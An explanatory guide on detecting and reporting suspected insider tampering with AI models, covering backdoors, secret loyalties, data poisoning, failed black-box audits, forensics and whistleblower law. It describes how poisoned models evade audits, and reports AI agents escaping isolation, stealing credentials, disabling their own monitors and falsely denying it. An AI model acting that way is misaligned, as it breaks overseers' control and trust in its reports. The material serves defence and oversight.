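# Reporting suspected sabotage of an AI model when the culprit may be inside the company

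## What model tampering is and why the usual report can fail

Model tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to an AI model's training data, training process, weights or deployed instructions. Outsiders can attempt it, but it is easier for insiders, who have legitimate access to a company's systems and can be anyone from a contractor to the chief executive. The stakes are highest at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because governments and other firms build on their models. An employee who notices signs of tampering would normally tell a manager or the security team, but if either was involved, the report alerts the culprit early on.

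### How a model is made, and how someone can alter it

A language model consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output. During training, the model predicts pieces of text, and a program adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. The first stage, pre-training, uses enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. The next stage, post-training, uses smaller and mostly private sets of examples and ratings to shape how the model answers, what it refuses and how it carries out tasks. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and one checkpoint eventually becomes the product. A program can compute a hash of a checkpoint file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Once the model is in service, the company also gives it standing written instructions,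 called the system prompt. Editing the system prompt changes the model's behaviour without any training.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on a model into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests tend to reveal it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. Its crudest form is an instilled bias, such as a slant towards one government's views, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model shows the hidden behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. One of the paper's examples is a coding model that writes subtly insecure software when context suggests it is working for the US government.

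A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about an advanced form in which the model finds opportunities to help its patron without needing a trigger, an ability they expected models to gain soon. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that researchers can already train simpler forms into models with downloadable weights, and that auditors who can only question the model from outside fail to detect them.

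How much access an attacker needs depends on the stage. Anyone can put poisoned text on the public web and hope that it gets past a developer's filters. Post-training data mostly sits on private systems, so corrupting it usually takes inside access, which also lets the attacker study the filters first. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic used just 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An attacker can also train a corrupted copy separately and replace the genuine file with it, which is the attack that hashes are good at exposing.

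### Who could do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely ones, though the two overlap because an intelligence service can recruit an employee. Other insiders may act alone, out of grievance or conviction. An outsider using an employee's stolen password looks like an insider in the logs. AI agents with access to a developer's code could also be responsible, and Anthropic plans for the possibility that its current models weaken the safety of the next generation by slipping bugs into code or designing flawed experiments.

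Executives are a special case because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would otherwise catch them. An executive can also claim to be the person who authorises changes. That claim fails if "unauthorised" means outside the company's own approval process, whatever the rank of the person who bypassed it. By that definition, a slant added on a chief executive's instruction and hidden from reviewers is tampering, while a slant the company publishes in its rules for the model is not, though it may be objectionable.

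Banerjee and Aarne base their argument about executives on the position executives hold and on analogy with Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron. Those were frauds on patients, regulators and investors, and Banerjee and Aarne cite no executive who has altered a model. They also note that junior engineers have hands-on access to data and weights and draw less notice than executives. An executive would probably need a junior engineer to run the job.

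### What has happened so far

The best-documented public case of an insider disrupting training is from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance confirmed the dismissal that October, called rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated" and said its large models were unaffected.

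Tian admits interfering with a colleague's work, but he and his former colleagues disagree about most of the rest, including how long it lasted. On a podcast in October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), Tian described about five manual interventions over some ten days, aimed at another intern who had been stopping other people's jobs. Within hours, five former colleagues replied in a signed statement that the sabotage ran from March to July 2024 and affected several projects, as Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026) reports. ByteDance had given the dates as June and July in its own notice, as Xu (2024) reported in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*.

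The colleagues' account of the search is one-sided, and Tian had not publicly answered its technical details by mid-October 2026, when Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) set out the timeline. For months, the colleagues say, the team thought the failures were caused by problems with storage, networking or hardware. Engineers worked in shifts around the clock. Tian was in the chat group and the daily meetings where they discussed what they suspected and what they would test next. On 30 July an engineer checking one troublesome machine found that somebody had altered a standard software library, and the login records showed that one person besides the machine's regular users had logged in. A supervisor asked Tian about the login that same day, and Tian said it was to study the code. The team found the suspected sabotage scripts in Tian's personal directory a day later, but they could have lost that evidence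 because the supervisor had asked Tian first.

ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. iFeng reports that the court of first instance awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both the larger damages claim and the demand for a public apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays a report by Bloomberg, which read the ruling, that Tian also forfeited all wages and describes the affair as a vigilante act.

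Even on Tian's own account, a junior person could break a colleague's training runs repeatedly before anyone stepped in. On the colleagues' account, it took months for anyone to suspect that a person was responsible. This was interference with training infrastructure, a kind of sabotage that Banerjee and Aarne leave outside their study. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned report, adds that Tian altered colleagues' finished weights, but it does not allege a hidden trigger or hidden loyalty. The engineers also did not face untrustworthy superiors, since management acted on the login record once the engineers had it.

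In a second Chinese case, described in ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), an engineer surnamed Wang used an old password in September 2024 to log in to a server cluster that Wang's department no longer had permission to use. Wang entered a command to delete another department's folder, which held its models and training data, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes. Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison, and the appeal failed in June 2026. The report gives no motive, and the damage was easy to notice. Better-known insider prosecutions, such as that of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, concern theft, which leaves the model unchanged. According to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026), a judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions in August 2026 but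 let the trade-secret convictions stand.

The incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, come closer to subversion. In February 2025 somebody changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok to keep it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI attributed the change to an employee who had come from OpenAI. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Gizmodo quotes xAI's explanation that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its review process for such changes "was circumvented".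 xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

If xAI's account is right, an insider twice changed what a widely used chatbot told the public. Outsiders have to trust xAI that the changes were unauthorised. xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. The Decoder pointed out that Musk had often promoted the same theme and asked whether somebody was steering Grok deliberately, which xAI's statement leaves open. Outsiders also cannot infer tampering from bad output, because a company can write the instructions behind it through its normal process. When Grok called itself "MechaHitler" that July, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) connected the failure with a directive in Grok's instructions,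 which xAI removed. All these episodes also concern instructions, which anyone with access can read and reverse in minutes, unlike changes to a model's weights.

The same month, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is the closest thing on record to a loyalty in a deployed model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* cites the episode as evidence that the threat is real, without naming Grok or Musk. It is weak evidence of tampering, because xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to information the model had about who built it, and nothing public contradicts that. The episode does show that a model that defers to one individual can reach customers without its developer having planned the deference.

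### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier developer is preparing a checkpoint for release in two weeks. During a routine check, the engineer finds that the file's hash does not match the one the training team recorded at the end of training. The engineer looks for an explanation in the log of training runs and discovers that someone used a security team member's credentials to delete an entry for a short extra run.

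Both findings are consistent with tampering, in which someone briefly post-trained the model to plant something, saved the new file over the old one and removed a trace of the work. They are also consistent with more ordinary explanations, such as a late fix that somebody approved but forgot to record, after which someone carelessly tidied the logs. A mismatched hash proves that the file differs from the recorded one, but not what differs or why. Credentials identify an account, which its owner, a colleague, an intruder or someone acting on an order may have used. A matching hash would not have ruled out tampering either, because weights change constantly during training and, as Banerjee and Aarne observe, there is no stable hash to check against until training stops. If someone had tampered with the model before then, the corrupted version would have been recorded as the genuine one.

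At most companies, the engineer would tell a manager. The manager would pass a suspected breach to the security team, which would bring in the legal department once an employee seemed to be at fault. Each of these is a recipient, meaning a person or group that receives a report. A recipient is compromised if they are the culprit, answer to the culprit, or would pass the report to the culprit. The engineer cannot tell which recipients are compromised because that depends on who the culprit is, which is the question the report is meant to raise.

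| Who made the change | Where the usual route takes the report |
| --- | --- |
| The security team member | To the culprit's own team, and quite possibly to the culprit, who knows the log system |
| The engineer's manager | To the culprit at the first step, where it may stop |
| An executive over security and legal | To two departments that brief the executive as part of their job |
| An intruder using the security member's login | To the right people, though the intruder may be reading their messages, and an innocent colleague falls under suspicion |
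| An AI agent running under that account | To the right people, unless similar agents sort the security team's incoming reports |
| Nobody (an approved fix, badly recorded) | To the right people, who can clear it up in an afternoon |

The immediate danger is that the culprit learns of the report before the evidence is safe. With a day's warning and enough access, the culprit could restore the original checkpoint, change the recorded hash to match the altered file, or write up an emergency fix that never took place. Even a recipient acting in good faith can tip off the culprit. A manager who asks in the team channel whether anyone recognises an odd training run alerts everyone in it. ByteDance's engineers, by their own account, similarly kept their suspect informed for months. Reporting to the legal department does not remove the risk either, because company lawyers act for the company. If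 the chief executive is the culprit, the lawyers would have to investigate the person who normally instructs them.

The engineer can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is to say nothing, or to wait so long that the effect is the same. The release goes ahead, logs expire on schedule, and if the model does carry a backdoor, customers build on it. In the fictional attack that opens *AI Integrity*, a corrupted coding model is discovered nine months after its release, and by then nobody can tell which software is safe.

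The other is a false accusation. Here the security team member may have done nothing worse than leave a session open. Suspicion easily shifts from one person to another. iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) cites people inside ByteDance as saying that Tian denied everything, said another intern was responsible, and went to the police to complain of rumours. A mistaken charge can also end the accuser's credibility, and it warns any real culprit elsewhere in the company and gives them a scapegoat.

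Telling several people quickly makes it harder for any one of them to bury the report, but it also means more people hear a suspicion that may be wrong. The engineer can limit the harm by reporting a mismatch and a deleted entry without accusing anyone, though everyone who checks the evidence will still see the account name in the log.

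## Telling sabotage from error

The engineer in the invented case has found a mismatched hash and a deleted log entry but has told nobody yet. Whether these findings justify a report, and what the engineer can claim in it, depends on how often ordinary mistakes leave the same traces.

### What each trace can prove

Anyone who can edit the recorded hash can make it match an altered file. Signed checkpoints make that harder. A program signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can later confirm that the holder of the key signed that exact file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each checkpoint along with its data sources, training settings and test results. But a valid signature proves only that somebody had the key. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) obtained a signing key for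 an internal OpenAI service in July 2026 and forged administrator credentials.

Loss curves help detect cruder attacks. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers routinely record it when they save a checkpoint. Adding random noise to the weights makes the loss jump, and anyone with the weights can detect ones set to zero by counting the zeros. A jump can also come from a hardware fault or a bad batch of data, so it warrants investigation but does not show intent. A smooth curve is only weak evidence against sabotage, because careful post-training can leave ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave models a hidden loyalty and found that their predictions in everyday conversations barely differed from those of the original models.

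Access logs record which account opened or changed a file, and run logs record which training jobs ran, when and on which machines. Together they can show that a file changed after training ended, which a hash cannot show. They are of little use if the culprit can edit them, and the deleted entry shows that at least one account in the invented company can. Even then, usage records kept by another team may show a job at the right time, because a training run also occupies processors and writes files.

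Investigators cannot tell sabotage from error by rerunning the training. Banerjee and Aarne note that the same training job does not produce exactly the same weights twice, so a different result would not prove sabotage. Saving the model's full state at every step would solve this, but it would require an impractical amount of storage for now.

Good data records list the source and date of web text, the model that generated any synthetic text, and every filter applied. An investigator can use them to show that somebody changed a dataset after its approval or that a run used unregistered data, but not that the registered data was harmless.

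### Why poisoned data is harder to find than a swapped file

When someone swaps or damages a checkpoint, a good copy usually exists, and an investigator can find the attack by comparing the two. Poisoned data goes in before there is a good copy, so the corrupted checkpoint gets a correct hash, a valid signature and a normal log entry. The investigator then has to find the poison in the data or the hidden behaviour in the model.

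Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, or word fragments. They calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker could still get enough through by supplying about 0.0003% of the training data. The calculation assumes that the 250 poisoned documents in Anthropic's experiment would also be enough for a far larger model, which nobody has shown. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for.

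Even an easily detected model swap goes unnoticed if nobody checks for it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher calls rough, treats swapped models as purely a security problem. Its author suspected in January 2026 that frontier developers did not yet reliably prevent swaps. If so, an attacker would have little reason to poison data instead. The engineer in the invented case caught the mismatch only because somebody had recorded a hash and the release routine included checking it.

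### What audits of the finished model catch

An engineer might skip the forensics and test whether the model behaves suspiciously. Lamerton and Roger measured how well this works in black-box auditing, where auditors can only question a model from outside. They used three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each had a secret loyalty to one politician. When a user showed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to take harmful action. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

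The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations designed to trigger it, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user was not extreme, and in at most 1% where the user supported a different politician. A tester would therefore be unlikely to find it by chance.

The researchers tried five scripted auditing methods:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
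- writing the start of its answer and letting it continue;
- writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad;
- prompting it without the usual chat format;
- letting it write both sides of a conversation.

They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, and repeated the tests at five levels of auditor knowledge. The table gives results for the three main models.

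| What the auditor knew | Detection by the five scripted methods | Petri |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from untouched models |
| The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0% | No clear difference |
| The condition that activates it | 0% | No clear difference |
| The politician's name, but not the condition | 3–6% per model; 17% for the best single method | No clear difference |
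| Both the name and the condition | 5–17% per model; 33% for the best single method | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits, but in 70% for one untouched model |

Each zero is based on 150 answers per model at each level, so the true rate could be as high as about 2%. The last row is unrealistic, since an auditor who knows both the name and the condition has little left to discover. Even in that row, an untouched copy of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers more often than the tampered copy did.

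Scripted questioning also produces false alarms. Across all the audits, an AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers upheld only 71 after checking them by hand. Models often invent a secret objective when a question suggests they have one. A model's "confession" is therefore very weak evidence unless it leads to behaviour that others can reproduce and that an untouched copy lacks.

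Checking the training data went better, though the numbers are tiny. The researchers mixed poisoned conversations with harmless ones so that 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total were poisoned. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then rated 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were. Of those with the top rating, 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 were poisoned, respectively.

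These figures measure how often an alarm was right, not how much of the poison the monitor caught, so they don't fully support the paper's conclusion that monitoring identifies poisoned samples reliably. A sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about a dozen poisoned conversations, so more than half of them probably didn't get the top rating. The poison was also blatant, with an assistant encouraging political violence. And if only a few hundred documents in an enormous dataset were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include none of them. Even so, one correct alarm is enough to start an investigation, which is more than the outside audits achieved without the politician's name.

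Forethought guessed in a note that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of early 2026. Lamerton and Roger's results are evidence against that guess for narrow loyalties. A broader loyalty, active in more situations, might be easier to notice. Frontier models are much larger than the ones in the study, and their developers can examine the weights and internal activity directly. Lamerton and Roger did not test such white-box methods, but they cite earlier work in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity exposed backdoors.

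### Ruling out innocent explanations quietly

A clean audit would be only weak evidence against sabotage, so the engineer would do better to spend the first hour looking for an ordinary explanation. Most of the checks only require reading records that anyone preparing a release would read anyway.

| Innocent explanation | Quiet check | Result that keeps sabotage open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bug in saving, copying or hashing | Recompute the hash, then do the same for neighbouring checkpoints | Only this file mismatches, and it loads and runs normally |
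| A mislabelled file | Compare its hash with those recorded for other checkpoints | It matches none of them |
| An emergency fix | Search change records and code reviews for an approval that predates the run | No approval, or one that somebody wrote afterwards |
| An approved red-team exercise, in which staff attack the company's own systems to test its defences | Read the company's rules for such exercises | The rules forbid touching a release candidate |

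None of these checks is conclusive. Somebody could have substituted an older checkpoint on purpose, and an executive could have arranged an approval in advance. An approval counts for more if a second person with no stake in the change signed it. The deleted log entry needs a separate check of whether an automatic clean-up removed other short runs of the same age.

A red-team exercise is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the people running it may have kept it secret from everyone the engineer could find to ask. The engineer should report the suspicion discreetly rather than ask around. If this is a red-team test, it was meant to prompt such a report, and whoever authorised it can confirm that it was an exercise.

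If the suspected person is on the security team, they may be able to see who has been reading which logs, so looking up their account history could tip them off. It is safer to keep to the normal release routine and leave the suspect file unchanged until someone can copy it safely.

### Putting numbers on the suspicion

Bayes' rule shows how far the two findings should move the engineer. It starts with the prior odds, meaning the odds of sabotage before seeing either finding, and multiplies them by how much likelier each finding is under sabotage than under innocent explanations. Suppose the prior probability is 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a mismatch is 5 times likelier under sabotage and a deleted entry 20 times likelier. Then:

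(1 ÷ 99) × 5 × 20 = 100 ÷ 99, or about 1 to 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 release candidates like this one, and someone has sabotaged 100 of them. If half of the sabotaged candidates show a mismatch, and 40% of those also have a deleted entry, 20 show both signs. If 10% of the other 9,900 show a mismatch, and 2% of those also have a deleted entry, about 20 more show both signs. A candidate with both signs is therefore about as likely to be sabotaged as not.

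The calculation treats the two signs as independent, which may be badly wrong. One person who makes a late fix, saves over the file and then tidies the log produces both signs. If that habit is common, perhaps 20% of the innocent mismatches also have a deleted log entry, rather than 2%. The innocent group then grows to 198, and the chance of sabotage falls to about 9%. Lowering the prior to 0.1% has nearly the same effect.

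| Prior probability of sabotage | If the signs are independent | If they often share an innocent cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% |

All these inputs are guesses. Nobody knows how often insiders tamper with models, and the few public cases aren't enough to estimate a rate. The calculation is still useful because it shows which guess matters most, and so what to check next. Here the engineer should look for a record of an approved fix. Suppose the search would find nothing 90% of the time under sabotage and 30% of the time otherwise. Starting from a 50% probability of sabotage, finding nothing would raise it to about 75%, while finding a properly dated approval would lower it to about 13%.

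If an audit detects a hidden loyalty 5% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers a 50% probability that the model has one only to 49%. The engineer should not let anyone dismiss the findings just because the model passed its tests.

Different actions also need different levels of confidence. A 9% chance that somebody has tampered with a model due for release in two weeks is ample reason to ask for a delay, but far from enough to accuse a colleague.

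### Whether someone altered the model, and who

The evidence so far helps show whether someone deliberately altered the model, while the name on the account helps show who did it. An accusation against the account's owner depends on both, so it is less likely to be true than the claim that sabotage occurred. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of sabotage at 50% and, if it was sabotage, the chance that the account's owner, the security team member, did it at 60%. The chance that the security team member is a saboteur is then 30%. The 60% may well be wrong, because thieves and AI agents can use an account as easily as its owner can.

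In OpenAI's July incident, an investigator who relied on account names alone would have blamed the wrong people. During internal cybersecurity tests, agents escaped the isolation meant to keep them off the internet. They found or stole other people's credentials, forged others, and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 19 July they had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

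OpenAI also had earlier signs that it did not connect. In late May, one team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. When heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know about the message board, and the outage looked to them like a contained fault. They closed a known security hole, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

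Two cases from October are closer to the deleted log entry. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team, treating an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to do so. Another agent removed a monitor while moving a program, then told the user that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too literally or tended to evade monitoring.

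These cases show why sabotage can be hard to tell from error. An agent told to tidy a log might delete the record of a run without any larger plan, and might then deny deleting it. The July and October cases concern test systems and monitoring, so they do not show that an agent has planted a backdoor in a model for release. But they make an agent a realistic suspect wherever agents work under employees' accounts.

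Such cases can also take a long time to surface. In September, OpenAI published its first six incident reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of the four added in October were rated "critical", and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed those two until months after they happened.

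To tell whether an agent or a person was responsible, investigators need the agent's tool calls (the commands it issued) and its instructions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, advises them to keep these records after a blocked request and to compare the agent's actions with the intended work. Investigators cannot rely on the agent's own summary instead, as the false denial in October shows. If they suspect a person, they would check which device opened the session and where the account's owner was at the time. An engineer usually cannot get those records without drawing attention, and does not need them to make a first report.

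### What the engineer can responsibly say

If the engineer has only the mismatch, they can say that the file due for release is not the one the training team recorded. Anyone can verify this, and it justifies asking for a pause, but not calling the mismatch "tampering".

Given the deleted entry as well, the engineer can add that someone using a particular account removed the record of a short run, and that tampering is one possible explanation. The report should list the innocent explanations already checked and those still open. If the account name has to appear, it should appear only in the copy of the log, identified as the account used rather than as the person responsible.

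The claim is stronger if the quiet checks find no approval and a direct comparison shows that the weights themselves changed after training ended. The engineer can then report the apparently unauthorised change as suspected tampering. Its effect on the model would still be unknown, and an audit that found no problems would not show that the change is harmless.

Hidden behaviour is the next level of evidence. If testers find a specific condition under which the release file does something harmful and the original checkpoint does not, the engineer can say that the altered file contains what looks like a backdoor. Someone else should be able to repeat the tests. A model's statement that it has a secret master does not count as evidence.

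A claim about who was responsible needs support from records that the account's owner could not have altered, such as device and session data or an agent's tool calls. Until investigators have those records, the engineer should say that the culprit is unknown, even if they are privately fairly sure.

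## Preserving evidence lawfully

The engineer's evidence is a file and a log, both on company servers where the culprit may be able to delete them. Copying them to a personal drive would guard against that, but it could get the engineer fired or sued, and it would let the company talk about the engineer's conduct instead of the model.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, shows how company rules can create this bind. It lists "exfiltration of internal information" and the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as security misconduct. It also treats taking documents outside the company's IT system as a form of theft "unless protected by law". But it allows employees to report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. An OpenAI engineer can therefore tell a regulator about the mismatched hash, but whether they can take the log with them depends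 on the law.

Dismissal is a real risk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this, and their letter says that one of them, Mikita Balesni, had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no specifics at the time, so the case doesn't show what the company counts as a violation.

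### Working within existing access

The engineer can create the safest evidence without moving any file, starting with a factual record written the same day. For the checkpoint, the record should give the time, the task that led to the check, the file's full path and size, the hash on record, the hash the engineer computed, and the command that produced it. For the log, it should give the exact search, the identifier of the deleted run, the time of the deletion and the account name. It should leave out guesses about motive. If the engineer later finds a mistake, they should add a dated correction rather than edit the original, because an edited note looks as if someone wrote it to fit the story.

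Computing a hash only reads the file, whereas renaming or moving it could change details that investigators need. A large transfer may also set off an alert to the security team. A live log is harder to hash because it keeps growing. If the release job normally allows it, the engineer can export the entries for a fixed period, leave the export on company storage and record its hash.

None of this stops anyone from deleting the originals. The engineer has to ask whoever controls the storage to keep them, without revealing the suspicion. For example, the engineer could ask the storage team to keep every checkpoint and log from the training run until three months after release, so that people can repeat the release tests. That reason is true, and the request is ordinary and doesn't single out one file. The engineer shouldn't invent a reason, because the company could later use the lie to discredit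 the report. Some storage systems also have a write-once setting that stops even administrators from deleting a file for a fixed period.

A legal hold, which is a formal instruction to keep records for a lawsuit or investigation, is stronger. OpenAI's policy treats ignoring one as misconduct, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. But a company's legal department normally issues the hold, and the notice goes to the people whose records matter, who may include the culprit. It is safer for someone to copy the records quietly before the notice goes out.

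### What a hash in a lawyer's file proves

SHA-256, a widely used hashing algorithm, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Suppose that on Monday the engineer gives a lawyer a signed note containing the suspect checkpoint's hash, and the lawyer records when it arrived. On Friday the culprit puts the original checkpoint back. A month later an investigator finds several old copies in backups and on a test cluster, and computes the hash of each to see which matches the one in the note.

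If one of them matches the note, it is bit-for-bit identical to the file the engineer hashed, and that file existed by Monday. The chance of a different file matching by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody has published a practical way to produce a match on purpose. The lawyer never needs to hold the model, and the hash reveals practically nothing about the weights.

A short log entry needs more care because someone could guess its wording, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. The engineer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it, and keeping a secret record of that number for later.

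The engineer cannot recover a deleted file from its hash. A one-terabyte checkpoint contains 8 trillion bits and the hash only 256, so a vast number of possible files share each hash, and nobody can tell from the hash alone which one was deleted. If the culprit destroys every copy, the note proves only that the engineer had those 64 characters on Monday, not which file they came from. The engineer therefore needs the retention request to preserve a copy and the hash to identify it later. A colleague who watched the check, or the company's record of it, could help show where the file came from.

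### The trade-secret immunity

Notes and hashes don't preserve the log's contents, so the engineer may want to give a lawyer the log itself. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) removes liability under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an attorney or to a federal, state or local official. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Contractors and consultants have the same protection as employees.

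CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) describes the Act's whistleblower immunity as a "cone of silence". Lawyers and officials already have duties of confidentiality, so a whistleblower can disclose a trade secret to law enforcement without revealing it to a competitor.

The immunity applies only to trade-secret law, so the company can still fire the engineer for breaking policy or sue for breach of contract. The U.S. Code also expressly leaves people liable for unlawful access "by unauthorized means". The law firm Pepper Hamilton (2019) gives the example of an employee who takes files, refuses to return them and claims immunity for both acquiring and disclosing them, but the statute's wording grants immunity only for disclosing them.

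It can also be hard to tell whether sabotage is a "suspected violation of law". A hacker who alters a model has probably committed a computer crime. A chief executive who has a subordinate with proper access alter it has broken the company's own rules, but it is less obvious which law the executive has broken.

That uncertainty can matter in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, an employer sued a former employee who had given documents to a lawyer. Foley's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* recounts that the court refused to dismiss the trade-secret claim because the employee had not yet filed a whistleblower suit. In *Christian v. Lannett*, the employee had already sued for discrimination, and in March 2018 the court accepted the immunity defence and dismissed the employer's claim. Foley thought this was the first time the defence had succeeded.

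*Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) points out that Unum had sued first. At that early stage the judge had to rely on the employer's account, which didn't show what violation the employee meant to report. Before handing over any documents, an engineer can reduce this risk by having the lawyer write a dated memo that names the suspected violation and the purpose of the disclosure.

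The criminal offence of trade-secret theft is harder to apply to a disclosure like this, because prosecutors must show that the person meant to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. That would be much harder to prove against an engineer who gives one log extract to a lawyer than against one who takes the model's weights home while negotiating a job with a competitor.

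### How courts judge employees who take documents

Judges have had to decide when an employer may fire someone for taking documents, mostly in discrimination cases. The Sixth Circuit's *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008) is a federal appeals decision about an insurance claims adjuster, Kathleen Niswander, who had joined a lawsuit over unequal pay. Niswander sent the lawyers confidential customer files that were irrelevant to the pay claim but would help her remember incidents of retaliation. The company fired her, and the court sided with the company after weighing six factors:

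- how the employee obtained the documents;
- who received them;
- how confidential they were and how relevant to the claim;
- why the employee handed them over;
- the scope of the employer's privacy policy;
- whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

The last factor hurt Niswander, who could have taken notes instead. The judges also held it against her that she had searched for the files rather than coming across them. They contrasted this with *Kempcke v. Monsanto*, in which a manager found apparent evidence of age discrimination on a company-issued computer and gave it to a lawyer. That manager's retaliation claim survived. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas*, an employee lost after going through a supervisor's desk and showing a colleague what was there.

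The Sixth Circuit added that a dismissal can stand if the employer honestly believed the employee had broken its policy, even if the employer was wrong. Niswander did defeat the insurer's counterclaim for wrongfully taking its property.

Joyce Quinlan, a human-resources director, copied company documents for a sex-discrimination suit and won in the Supreme Court of New Jersey (*Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp*, 2010). The court used a similar test with seven factors. One was how good a reason the employee had for copying a document instead of describing it to a lawyer, who could then demand it through the courts. An engineer who copied files for fear that they would be deleted would rely on that factor.

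The law firm Proskauer, which had filed a brief for an employers' association in the case, called the test "murky" in *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers With Little Protection* (2010). The decision also protects employees less than it first appears to, because the verdict rested on the lawyers' use of a document, not on Quinlan's copying, as Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim* explains.

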